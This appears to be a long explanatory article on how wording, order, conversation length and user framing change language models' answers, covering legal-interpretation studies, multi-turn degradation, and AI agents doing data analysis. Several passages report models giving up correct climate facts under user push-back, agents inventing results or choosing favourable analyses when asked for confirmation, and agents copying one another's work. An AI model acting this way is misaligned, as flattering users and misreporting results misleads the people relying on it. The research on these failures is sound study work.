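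| Question | Answer that means "covered" | Verdicts against the model's own majority |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | yes | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | yes | 13% |
| Is John not covered, yes or no? | no | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | yes | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | no | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | no | 61% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | yes | 44% |
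| Is John covered? A: covered. B: not covered. | A | 39% |
| Is John covered? A: not covered. B: covered. | B | 24% |

The facts and the policy are the same in all nine forms, so a consistent model would always reach the same verdict. That happened in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, and GPT-4 accounted for 5 of those 9 combinations. Overall, 32% of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict across the nine forms. Deciding every verdict by coin toss would give about 36%.

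In the weakest models, the likely cause is a tendency to give one particular answer. A model that always answered "yes" or "A" would find John covered under five of the forms and not covered under the other four. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model's answers split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios. Even on the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models gave the same answer for at least 127 scenarios, so their answers depended little on the policy or the loss.

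The order of the answer options also mattered, though a lawyer would hardly consider it part of the question. Based on the counts, swapping options A and B reversed the verdict in at least 15% of model-scenario combinations, and changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" reversed it in at least 4%. These figures are minimums because the counts do not reveal every reversal.

Unanimity across nine forms is a strict standard, though, because a single odd verdict breaks it. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine forms in 125 of the 138 scenarios. In the three forms with the most reversals, the model is asked to disagree with a statement or to agree with a negative one, and people can find such questions confusing too. The human participants did not answer all nine forms, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been. But the difficult forms explain only part of the inconsistency.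 When Purushothama and colleagues removed those three and the first version with lettered options, the verdicts under the remaining five forms were still unanimous only 33% of the time.

Purushothama and colleagues took each verdict from the probabilities of the first word of the answer, a method that Hua and colleagues criticized for marking correct answers wrong. They compared these verdicts with ones extracted by hand from the written answers, and found the probabilities more reliable. The method also prevented the models from reasoning before answering, which makes the test less like a lawyer's ordinary use of a chatbot.

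### How well the verdicts matched people's

GPT-4 came closest to the human participants. On the plain yes-or-no question, its probabilities predicted the human majority's verdict in 83% of scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. The researchers used the human answers to choose the best cutoff between GPT-4's two verdicts, so 83% is a generous figure. The largest instruction-trained Llama model reached 79%, and the other 13 models ranged from 38% to 69%.

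Some of GPT-4's errors were large. In one scenario, a sculptor filled a bathtub with paint to dip sculptures in it, and the tub cracked and leaked through the floor. The policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source." Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4's answers strongly favored coverage.

Purushothama and colleagues argue that a tool is no use for settling what words mean if it gets about one verdict in six wrong. They also discuss a more favorable study by Eric Martínez, who used questions from decided court cases. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of them, and Martínez concluded that models can track ordinary opinion at least as well as courts do. Comparing models with courts is fair, because judges also misjudge how the public understands a word. The study supports Newsom's proposal to use a chatbot as one source among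 several, but it doesn't justify relying on a single reply. Martínez asked only yes-or-no questions, and the nine-form experiment found that a model's match with people depended heavily on the form of the question. For the largest instruction-trained Llama model, one form produced a negative correlation with people's answers.

### Two thousand paraphrases of a contract dispute

Newsom's opinion drew on Arbel and Hoffman (2023), who proposed in *Generative Interpretation* that courts use language models to estimate what the parties to a contract meant. Their opening example is the litigation after Hurricane Katrina, in which billions of dollars depended on whether "flood" in an insurance exclusion included water released by failed levees. The appeals court held that it did, after consulting four dictionaries, an encyclopedia, two treatises and many earlier cases.

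Arbel and Hoffman instead had models turn the flood clause and a set of possible causes into lists of numbers, and measured the distances between them. Rainfall and storms were closer to the clause than "joy," which they had included as a check. They read the overall pattern as support for the court's view that a flood can have unnatural causes. They found such distances fragile, so they combined results from ten models, but still argued that their method was cheaper, quicker and easier to repeat than the court's.

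*Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), by Jonathan Choi, tested whether rewording the prompt changes conclusions of this kind. Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios from Arbel and Hoffman, who had tried 20 machine-written paraphrases. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the relative probability of the two possible answers varied considerably with the wording. This held across different models, training methods and ways of processing the output.

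Some of the paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so part of that variation may reflect a change in the question itself. The nine forms avoid this problem by keeping the content fixed, and they cover far more scenarios, but they sample only a few of the ways a lawyer might write the question. Although the two experiments have different weaknesses, their results support the same conclusion. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein similarly argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that the experimental results of the method's supporters are "brittle and frequently arbitrary."

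This sensitivity gives each side in a lawsuit a reason to search for a prompt that favors it. Newsom replied that lawyers can already shop for helpful dictionary definitions, and that publishing the prompts guards against abuse. Publishing a prompt lets the other side rerun it and try its own. But a lawyer who tried 50 prompts and published only one would still mislead readers, so disclosure has to include the discarded prompts too.

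### The same legal question twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured how much models' answers varied between runs when the wording stayed exactly the same, whereas all of the tests above changed the wording. They collected 500 decisions of federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. A language model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that the tested models would be less likely to recognize it. Three models then judged which side should win. Each answered every question 20 times, at the setting meant to make the software always choose the most probable token.

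| Model | Questions on which its 20 answers were not all the same | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also gave 50 of the questions to OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering and whose randomness users couldn't turn off. Its answers varied on 28% of them. Nobody outside the companies knows why the other models varied at a setting that should have prevented it. One possibility is that different servers round numbers slightly differently, which is enough to change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely.

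A single different answer out of 20 counts as instability here, so the first column overstates how often a user would see a reversal. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The answers gave different weight to the same arguments, as the judges had. But someone who reads only one answer gets a well-argued case for one side and no sign that another run might favor the other.

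Only 24 of the 500 questions produced varying answers from all three models, so the results don't strongly support the idea that a model's answers vary only when the case is close. When one model's answers to a question varied, at least one other model's usually didn't. Consistency wasn't a sign of accuracy either. Claude 3.5 was by far the most consistent of the three, but its answers matched the court's only slightly more often than chance. However, the cases were all hard, and the models saw a summary of about 665 words, while the judges had the full record.

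### Whether newer models have solved the problem

Few lawyers would now choose the models in these experiments, and newer ones seem steadier. In a 2026 follow-up to the nine-form study, Dawson Petersen and colleagues tested GPT-5 with fewer forms of the question and new human judgments. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes in the prompt when it reasoned before answering, but that its verdicts still did not match people's well. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, similarly write that leading commercial models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones, but can still give an implausible answer when a user demands a yes or no. Schneider helped write both earlier studies, so this is not an independent assessment, though in it he concedes a point against his own group's best-known result.

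*Silicon Formalism* (2026) is more favorable to the models. It compared GPT with human judges on a dispute over an accident, and varied the court, the place of the accident and which party deserved sympathy. GPT followed the law at least as often as the judges in every condition, and sympathy had no significant effect on either. This is good evidence that a current model can ignore irrelevant facts when the law gives a clear answer. It is weaker evidence about disputes over what a rule covers, such as the meaning of "landscaping."

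Current models differ in how much wording affects their answers. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote the facts in expert-written legal test questions, first in the words of a calm layperson and then in those of a distressed one. Of the three frontier models tested, some were almost completely unaffected and others were not. A lawyer therefore can't assume that a new model is insensitive to wording, though the reversals in the nine-form table are probably a poor guide to how a leading model would behave today.

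### What a steady answer can hide

A model that answered "covered" to all nine forms every time could still mislead a lawyer if "landscaping" has two reasonable readings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones. The definition also includes vague terms, which have one meaning but an uncertain boundary. "Landscaping" is both ambiguous and vague. It can mean work with plants or any reshaping of land, and even under the second meaning it isn't obvious that a trampoline belongs.

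In insurance law, a court enforces a clear term as written but generally reads an ambiguous one in favor of the policyholder, so the existence of two readings can decide a case. If 60% of English speakers would say that a trampoline isn't landscaping and 40% would say that it is, a model that always answers "not covered" agrees with the majority, but a court might treat the word as ambiguous and find for the policyholder. The Katrina litigation was largely about whether "flood" was ambiguous, because the policyholders first had to persuade the judges that it was.

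In the nine-form experiment, the researchers fitted a straight line relating GPT-4's probabilities to the share of people who answered "covered." The line implies that when GPT-4 put all its probability on "not covered," about 30% of people would still say "covered," and that when it put all its probability on "covered," nearly 20% would not. People can therefore disagree even when the model is confident, which makes its probability a poor substitute for a survey. An older model, InstructGPT, also overestimated how much people agreed, although adding examples to the prompt reduced the error.

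Judges choose between readings every day, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model must often choose one too if it is to be useful. They are concerned that a chatbot's user may take a fluent answer as final, whereas a judge gives reasons under a known procedure and the losing side can appeal. They also point out that one model answers many people, so its choice of meaning spreads much further than one person's would.

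The form of the question is part of the problem. The human participants in the insurance study could answer "can't decide," but the models had only two options. Bard could answer freely when Newsom asked it about the trampoline, and it set out both definitions. So a lawyer who wants to know whether there is a second reading should not ask for a yes or no.

### What a legal request has to contain

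The prompts about the trampoline case were also underspecified, which no change of wording could have fixed. Newsom's prompts and the nine forms all left out Snell's insurance application, which decided the real case. A model that answered every version perfectly would still have missed the ground on which Snell lost.

The request first has to specify the legal test. "Is John covered?" could be a question about what ordinary speakers would say, what a court would decide, or whether the word is ambiguous, and the right answers can differ. "Covered" also combines an insurer's duty to defend a policyholder in court with its duty to pay the damages. The duty to defend depends mainly on what the complaint alleges, and in Alabama it is broader than the duty to pay. The invented John has already lost in court and wants his money back, while Snell also wanted his insurer to defend a lawsuit that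 was still in progress.

The jurisdiction matters because the application counted as part of the policy only under Alabama law. Newsom thought the state's statute required the policy to incorporate the application, but Alabama's highest court had ruled otherwise. A court in a state that took Newsom's view might have had to decide what "landscaping" means. Place can also affect the meaning of a word. When Newsom's chambers asked ChatGPT about "toboggan," it described a sled but not the knitted cap the word also means in parts of the American South. The document's date belongs in the request too, because courts look for the meaning a word had when the parties adopted the text.

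The model also needs the full clause and anything that must legally be read with it. Snell's policy required that the injury "arises from" landscaping, which raises a separate question about the wooden cap the girl struck. A request that quotes only the word "landscaping" leaves out the words that raise that question.

Finally, the lawyer should specify in the request whether they want one conclusion or the best case for each reading. Schneider and Anastasopoulos think models are probably most useful here for producing arguments on both sides, which a person then checks. For Snell's case, a lawyer might write: "Under Alabama law, does the insurer have a duty to defend against the attached complaint? I attach the full policy, its endorsements and the application. If 'landscaping' has more than one reasonable reading, argue for each from these documents, then explain what follows if a court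 finds the word ambiguous."

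## Order and timing: the same facts rearranged or given over a conversation

Snell's lawyer could give a chatbot the policy, the complaint and the insurance application in one message, or ask about coverage first and attach the application only after reading the answer. The model ends up with the same documents either way, so its final answer should be the same. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this in more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models.

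### One instruction cut into pieces

Laban and colleagues started with about 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task. GPT-4o split each instruction into pieces with one item of information each, and the researchers checked and edited the results. One math problem was to find how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first piece was the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight. The other pieces covered his sister, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting.

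Each model received the task in three forms: the original instruction, a single message listing all the pieces, and a conversation with at most one new piece per message. In the conversations, a small language model played the user and chose the piece that best fitted the last reply. Nobody told the tested model that more information was coming. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, a correct answer at any point counted as a success, so the model had more chances to succeed in a conversation than with a single message.

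Even so, scores in the conversations were 39% lower on average than with the original instruction. With the single list they were only about 5% lower, so the rewording explains little of the loss. GPT-4.1 shows the pattern (scores are out of 100, and the captions and summaries earn partial credit):

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
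| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Math problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem. But the same two models performed no worse when they translated a document given to them two sentences at a time. A new sentence leaves the earlier translation intact, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

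### An early guess that later facts don't correct

Suppose a model is given only Jay's rate of 20 snowballs an hour and his target of 60, and answers that he needs 3 hours. The user then mentions the melting. A model that restarts the calculation subtracts the 8 snowballs that melt each hour, which leaves a gain of 12 an hour, and answers 5 hours. A model that patches its first answer might reason that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them, for a total of 4.2 hours. That is wrong because snowballs also melt during the extra 1.2 hours, so Jay has only about 50 after 4.2 hours.

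This reply is invented, but Laban and colleagues print a real conversation that went wrong in a similar way. The task was to add up the calories in some baked goods, and the correct total was 85,000. Llama 3.1 8B first described four pastries unrelated to the problem. It kept revising its assumptions as it received the real facts, and its final answer counted only the calories in the mini blueberry muffins.

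On the Python and math tasks, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Answers also grew longer with each attempt, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from the original instruction. Models may guess early on problems that are harder for other reasons, so these comparisons don't prove that early guesses cause the failures.

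Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took 2,973 finished conversations from the same benchmark, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged," and had the model write its last answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average.

Then they picked 237 conversations that had clearly gone worse than the single message and replaced one of the model's replies at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final answer. Some would have improved anyway, because the researchers chose them for their failures and tried several replacements in each. But in a control with one model, Qwen3-14B, the replacements helped more than rerunning the conversation. So a bad early reply does spoil some conversations, but removing the model's replies from all of them recovers little of the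 lost performance on average. The user's facts are still scattered over many messages, and some of them may make less sense without the replies they responded to.

### Best runs and worst runs

Because Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times, they could separate a fall in what a model can do from a rise in how much its results vary. If $S$ is the set of ten scores for one instruction, they define

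$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude, $A$, is roughly the score of the best run, and unreliability, $U$, is roughly the gap between the best run and the worst. Giving the task over a conversation instead of in the original instruction lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%, which left a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same task.

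Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly lose reliability rather than ability, but their definitions favor that conclusion. On a task scored as right or wrong, a model that succeeds in two to eight of its ten runs scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. If it drops from ten successes to three, its aptitude stays at 100, but the user's chance of a correct answer falls from 100% to 30%. The figures do show that a model that fails in one conversation can often succeed in another.

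Turning off the random choice of tokens cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points with the original instruction. It helped much less in conversations, where about 30 points remained even when the simulated user's randomness was off too. Small numerical differences can still change a token, and one different token in an early reply can change every message after it.

### What has improved in newer models

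Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks. The headline gives 33% as a maximum, but the article compares it with the earlier average of 39%, so the typical improvement may be larger than these figures suggest.

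Li and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o. The size of the loss depended heavily on the model and the task, and the models that did best with a complete instruction didn't always lose the least in conversation. Across all five, the models did clearly worse in conversation than with a single message in 977 of 2,989 comparisons, or about a third. Each comparison used one run of each kind, so chance accounts for some of these.

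Training can remove much of the problem, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to hold back or ask for a missing detail until they had enough information. This made them hold back too often, so in the second stage each model learned to match, at the end of a conversation, the token probabilities its original version produced when given all the pieces in one message. The training closed 75% to 100% of the gap on math problems. No stronger model supplied the answers, which supports the researchers' view that the models already had the ability.

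Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also argue that the models don't lack ability. Without changing the models, they added a program that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions, and this significantly reduced the loss.

Other tests also found lower scores later in a conversation, but they are weaker evidence about timing because the later messages contain new requests. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7% to 68.6% by the second follow-up request. The judge did not see earlier tool results, so it may have marked down some answers unfairly. *TurnWise* (2026) uses a better baseline, comparing each model with its own performance on single messages, and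 still found that GPT-5 Chat did worse in conversation. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

### Order within a single prompt

Putting all the facts in one message avoids the problem of timing, but they still have to come in some order. Research on the effect of order began with worked examples, such as a few film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" placed before the one the model has to label. Yao Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, rearranged such examples and found that some orders gave excellent results while others were close to guessing. An order that worked well for one model often worked badly for another.

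When an order failed, the model tended to give nearly every review the same label. A likely reason is that the last examples have the most influence, so ending a prompt with two positive reviews makes "positive" more probable for any new review. This problem comes up less often now because models trained to follow instructions can label a review without examples.

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and up to 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when that document was near the beginning or end of the set. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes did worse than with no documents. One proposed explanation is that text in the middle lacks the advantages of text at either end, because text at the beginning can influence how the model processes everything after it, and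 the signals that mark each token's position tend to favor text close to where the model writes its response.

Laban and colleagues found a similar pattern across messages. In their summary task, the user supplied new documents in each message. In the eighth summary, 20% of the citations were to documents from the latest message, compared with 8% each for the second and third. The effect was usually weaker in more capable models.

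More recent results also suggest that position matters most for weak models. In the long dialogues of *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), the four lowest-scoring model configurations were especially poor at finding easily missed details from much earlier in the conversation. The top scorer, GPT-5.5, got 77.2% with partial credit but only 41.1% under strict scoring. Those scores cover several skills, so they don't show how many of the lost points were due to position.

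The order of premises, the facts from which a conclusion follows, can affect a model's accuracy even in a short problem. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), by Xinyun Chen and colleagues, shuffled the premises of logic problems without changing their content. Accuracy was highest when the premises appeared in the order a proof would use them, and shuffling lowered it by more than 30% in some cases. Models seem to do best when the next fact they need is also the next one in the text, because they write their reasoning from left to right. In math word problems, models sometimes used the numbers in the order they appeared, even when the story required another order.

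A model that reasons at length before answering can first restate the facts in a useful order, which should reduce the effect of order. Order can't explain much of what Laban and colleagues found, because they shuffled the single lists as a check and discarded any instruction whose average score then fell below 80% of the original.

### Objections to a correct answer

A user can also change an answer late in a conversation by disagreeing with it, without adding any fact. UNESCO and University College London tested this for a report released at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers took climate questions that 15 models had answered correctly and had a simulated user challenge the answers. The user first disagreed, then claimed expertise, and finally cited invented evidence.

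*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that all 15 models tested gave up some correct answers when users objected, and that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Some models ended up denying basic facts, such as that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection, so if a model lost 33 of every 100 answers, it lost about 26 of them at that point.

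Changing an answer because of plain disagreement is harder to defend than changing it because of evidence, even invented evidence, which a model may be unable to check. But the eight-in-ten figure doesn't show that disagreement is more persuasive than evidence, because the disagreement always came first. Any answer that would have changed under any pressure had already changed before the evidence was given. Some of the fall may also be run-to-run variation, because an answer that starts out correct can only stay correct or get worse.

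Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the report does not give results for each model in this experiment. Illingworth tried the same three kinds of pressure in 27 conversations about three false climate claims. Claude and Gemini rejected the claims in every reply. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, in four of those after the user claimed to be a climate scientist. None of the three chatbots changed its answer at the first objection. The test was small and informal, but it suggests that the behavior differs a lot between products.

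A University of Arizona study of seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, also found large differences. University of Arizona News' *Study* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm false statements that a user kept repeating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. All seven were more easily swayed on obscure topics, which may be one reason models resisted Illingworth's well-known climate claims more. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as easiest to persuade, but mainly because it often answered sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably interpret those replies.

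The Arizona study also tested second chances after wrong answers, and four of the seven models corrected their errors every time. Changing an answer helps when it is wrong, but the user often doesn't know whether it is. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and the user objects to every answer. If the model corrects all 10 errors but gives up 30% of its correct answers, it ends with 73 right. An objection is more useful when it gives a reason the model can check, such as a figure from a named document. Claimed expertise is not such a reason, as the medical tests with invented clinicians showed.

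### A new prompt or a longer thread

These results suggest that a user with a bad answer should put everything into a new prompt instead of adding another correction. Laban and colleagues tested part of this advice with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the four tasks that have right or wrong answers:

| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one list, in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
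| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier ones repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all of them in a last message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating all the facts at the end of the old conversation recovered about half of the loss, and giving the same facts in a new conversation recovered all of it. The old conversation therefore hurt the model's answers even after the model had every fact in one place. Li and colleagues removed the model's replies but left the facts scattered, which improved results only a little. The two studies used different models and scoring, but together they suggest that a user should both gather the facts in one place and leave out the model's old replies.

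The evidence for this advice has limits. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are old models, and newer ones may lose less. The simulated user also supplied only the next fact and never said what was wrong with an answer. A real user who writes "you forgot that snowballs keep melting during the extra time" gives the model more help, so a short correction may work well for a single, clearly identified mistake. A conversation also works well when each request can stand alone, as in the translation test.

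More importantly, every list in the experiment was complete, because the researchers made it from a complete instruction. Real users often don't have one. Laban and colleagues cite another experiment in which people tried to convey a complete instruction through a chat and succeeded only 34% of the time. The patients in the Oxford trial had the same difficulty conveying all their symptoms. A new prompt that lacks the decisive fact will fail however well the user organizes it.

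Conversation works better while the user is still finding out what the task needs. Snell's lawyer may not realize that the insurance application matters until the model asks which documents form part of the policy. Telling the model at the start not to answer the main question yet helps, although Chen and colleagues warn that such instructions often fail to stop models from answering early.

Laban and colleagues suggest that once the missing facts are known, users ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with that text. Users should check the text first, because the model may have mixed its own guesses with their facts. In the calorie problem, for example, the model could include the four irrelevant pastries in its summary.

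## Data analysis: what happens when the request states a desired result

Two competent statisticians can start from the same data and question and reach different conclusions, because an analysis involves many choices that the question doesn't settle. If several analyses are defensible and the request states a desired result, a model can choose the analysis that favors that result without making an identifiable mistake.

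*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) showed how much these choices matter when people analyze data. Twenty-nine teams, with 61 analysts in all, used the same data to test whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty of the teams found statistically significant evidence that they are (usually meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 5% of the time). The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31.

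The teams used 21 combinations of covariates, which are the other variables an analysis adjusts for. An analyst might adjust for yellow cards, for example, because rougher players collect more of them. But referees give those cards too, so the adjustment could hide part of the bias the teams were looking for. Silberzahn and colleagues found that the analysts' earlier beliefs, their expertise and the rated quality of their work did not readily explain why their results differed.

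### What 150 agents did with a neutral request

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as code and files. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same record of every trade and price quote for a large American index fund from 2015 to 2024. Each agent estimated how much six features of the market had changed per year, and the request did not ask for any particular result. The agents worked in isolation because some had found and copied one another's work in trial runs.

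The table's third column shows the width of the range containing the middle half of the agents' estimates. The last column shows the share of the variation between agents that the choice explained.

| Feature | Median change per year | Width of the middle half | Most influential choice | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 points | Absolute or signed values, and which measure | 17% |
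| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.21% | 0.43 points | Logarithms or original units | 88% |
| Realized spread (a dealer's earnings on a trade) | 4.75% | 5.28 points | How much weight large trades get | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84% | 10.69 points | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.08% | 0.54 points | Logarithms or original units | 21% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −10.31% | 10.34 points | Which measure | 62% |

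Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6%. Both can be right, because the fund's price rose over the period, so fewer shares could be worth more dollars. The results differed because "volume" is ambiguous, and agents had to choose the estimand (the exact quantity to be estimated) themselves. Other choices were more technical. Among agents that measured market efficiency by autocorrelation (how well one price change predicts the next), those that used absolute values found a median rise of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the plus and minus signs found a fall of 0.6%.

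The underlying model also influenced which method an agent used. Of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87% used autocorrelation to measure market efficiency, while every agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 used a different measure. When Gao and Xiao repeated the test with 35 copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 34 measured volume by counting shares, and the middle half of their estimates spanned 1.7 points. A user who ran Codex several times would see close agreement and might never learn that "volume" had another meaning.

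After reading other agents' written reviews of their work, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five top-rated reports. This reduced the spread by 80% to 99% where agents converged on one measure, but largely because they imitated the reports. When measuring volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

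### Five ways to present the same hypothesis

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested what happens when the request favors one result. They ran agents on two Claude models and two Qwen models, and each agent had to decide whether a dataset supported a hypothesis. The three datasets were the soccer data, an experiment on whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and American election surveys. The hypothesis for the surveys was that people who watch more television news hold policy positions that fit their stated ideology more closely. They fixed the estimand for each dataset so that agents couldn't disagree merely because they had measured different quantities.

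The request came in five versions. The neutral version asked for a rigorous analysis. Two others kept that text; one added that the hypothesis was probably false, and the other added that it was probably true and that the user needed the result for a journal article. The last two asked the agent to search for analyses that favored the hypothesis and present the most favorable one, and the stronger of them made this the agent's main objective.

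The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the strongest confirmation-seeking version than with the "probably false" version, by 34 percentage points for the television data and 66 points for the programming data. Support increased in all four models. The difference between "probably false" and "probably true" was modest by comparison.

However, the confirmation-seeking versions changed the stated goal and also replaced the neutral instructions, and they recommended methods likely to favor the hypothesis. The gaps of 34 and 66 points therefore measure the effect of asking for a selective analysis, which is a much stronger intervention than expressing a hope. A researcher who writes "I think this is true" is closer to the "probably true" version, which had little effect here.

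### What the audit removed and what it missed

Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited every run by reading the full record, including the code and its output. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The failures included runs with invented results, the wrong estimand or no measure of uncertainty. The audit rejected far more of the confirmation-seeking runs:

| Version of the request | Runs rejected |
|---|---|
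| Hypothesis probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Hypothesis probably true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | 57% |

Runs rejected in the audit were much more likely to involve searching through many analyses or overstating the findings. Excluding these runs narrowed the differences between versions but did not eliminate them. Bertran and colleagues do not say whether the gaps of 34 and 66 points were measured before or after the audit, so the size of the remaining effect is unclear.

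The auditor also did not reliably catch one simple kind of error. In fewer than 1% of runs, the agent got the direction of its own result backward, for example by reporting support when the estimate pointed the other way. The researchers corrected these cases with a short program that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction.

A more serious limitation is that the audit judged each run separately. If a user runs 50 sound analyses and publishes the only one that supports the hypothesis, that analysis would pass, because its only flaw is how the user chose it. The same problem arises when a lawyer tries 50 prompts and discloses one. Bertran and colleagues found that even the runs that passed differed on the direction of the effect in the television data, so a user could pick either answer.

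### When a stated belief is enough

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a belief can have a large effect when agents can try more analyses. They asked Claude Code agents four questions, including whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. Each agent received a short paragraph stating one of two opposing beliefs and an instruction to analyze the data rigorously. It then ran ten rounds of ten analyses, able to see the results of earlier rounds, and chose one of the 100 as its final answer.

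Agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results on all four questions. On the immigration question, pro-immigration agents tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, while anti-immigration agents tended to report that it reduces support. The average gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analyzed the same data. A smaller gap appeared even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection to welfare attitudes.

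The agents logged every analysis, so the researchers could see where the gap came from. The gap was close to zero in the first round and grew as the agents decided what to try next. In one example, two agents got nearly the same slightly negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and set out to adjust for them. The gap widened again when the agents picked their final analyses.

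An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 final analyses. Three human experts reviewed each analysis in a sample of 40, and a majority passed 78% of them. The experts often disagreed with one another, so the 78% figure is rough. They saw a summary of the final analysis, with about as much detail as a published article, but did not see the 99 analyses the agent had discarded.

Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone could reasonably have run. They call this the m-value:

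$$m(t_0) = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}$$

Here $t_0$ is the reported result and $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those that passed review. If 2% of these analyses give a result at or below the reported one, the m-value is 0.04. The researchers built a collection of 4,392 such analyses for the immigration question, and 71% of them estimated a negative effect. Of the analyses human teams reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn at random from the same collection.

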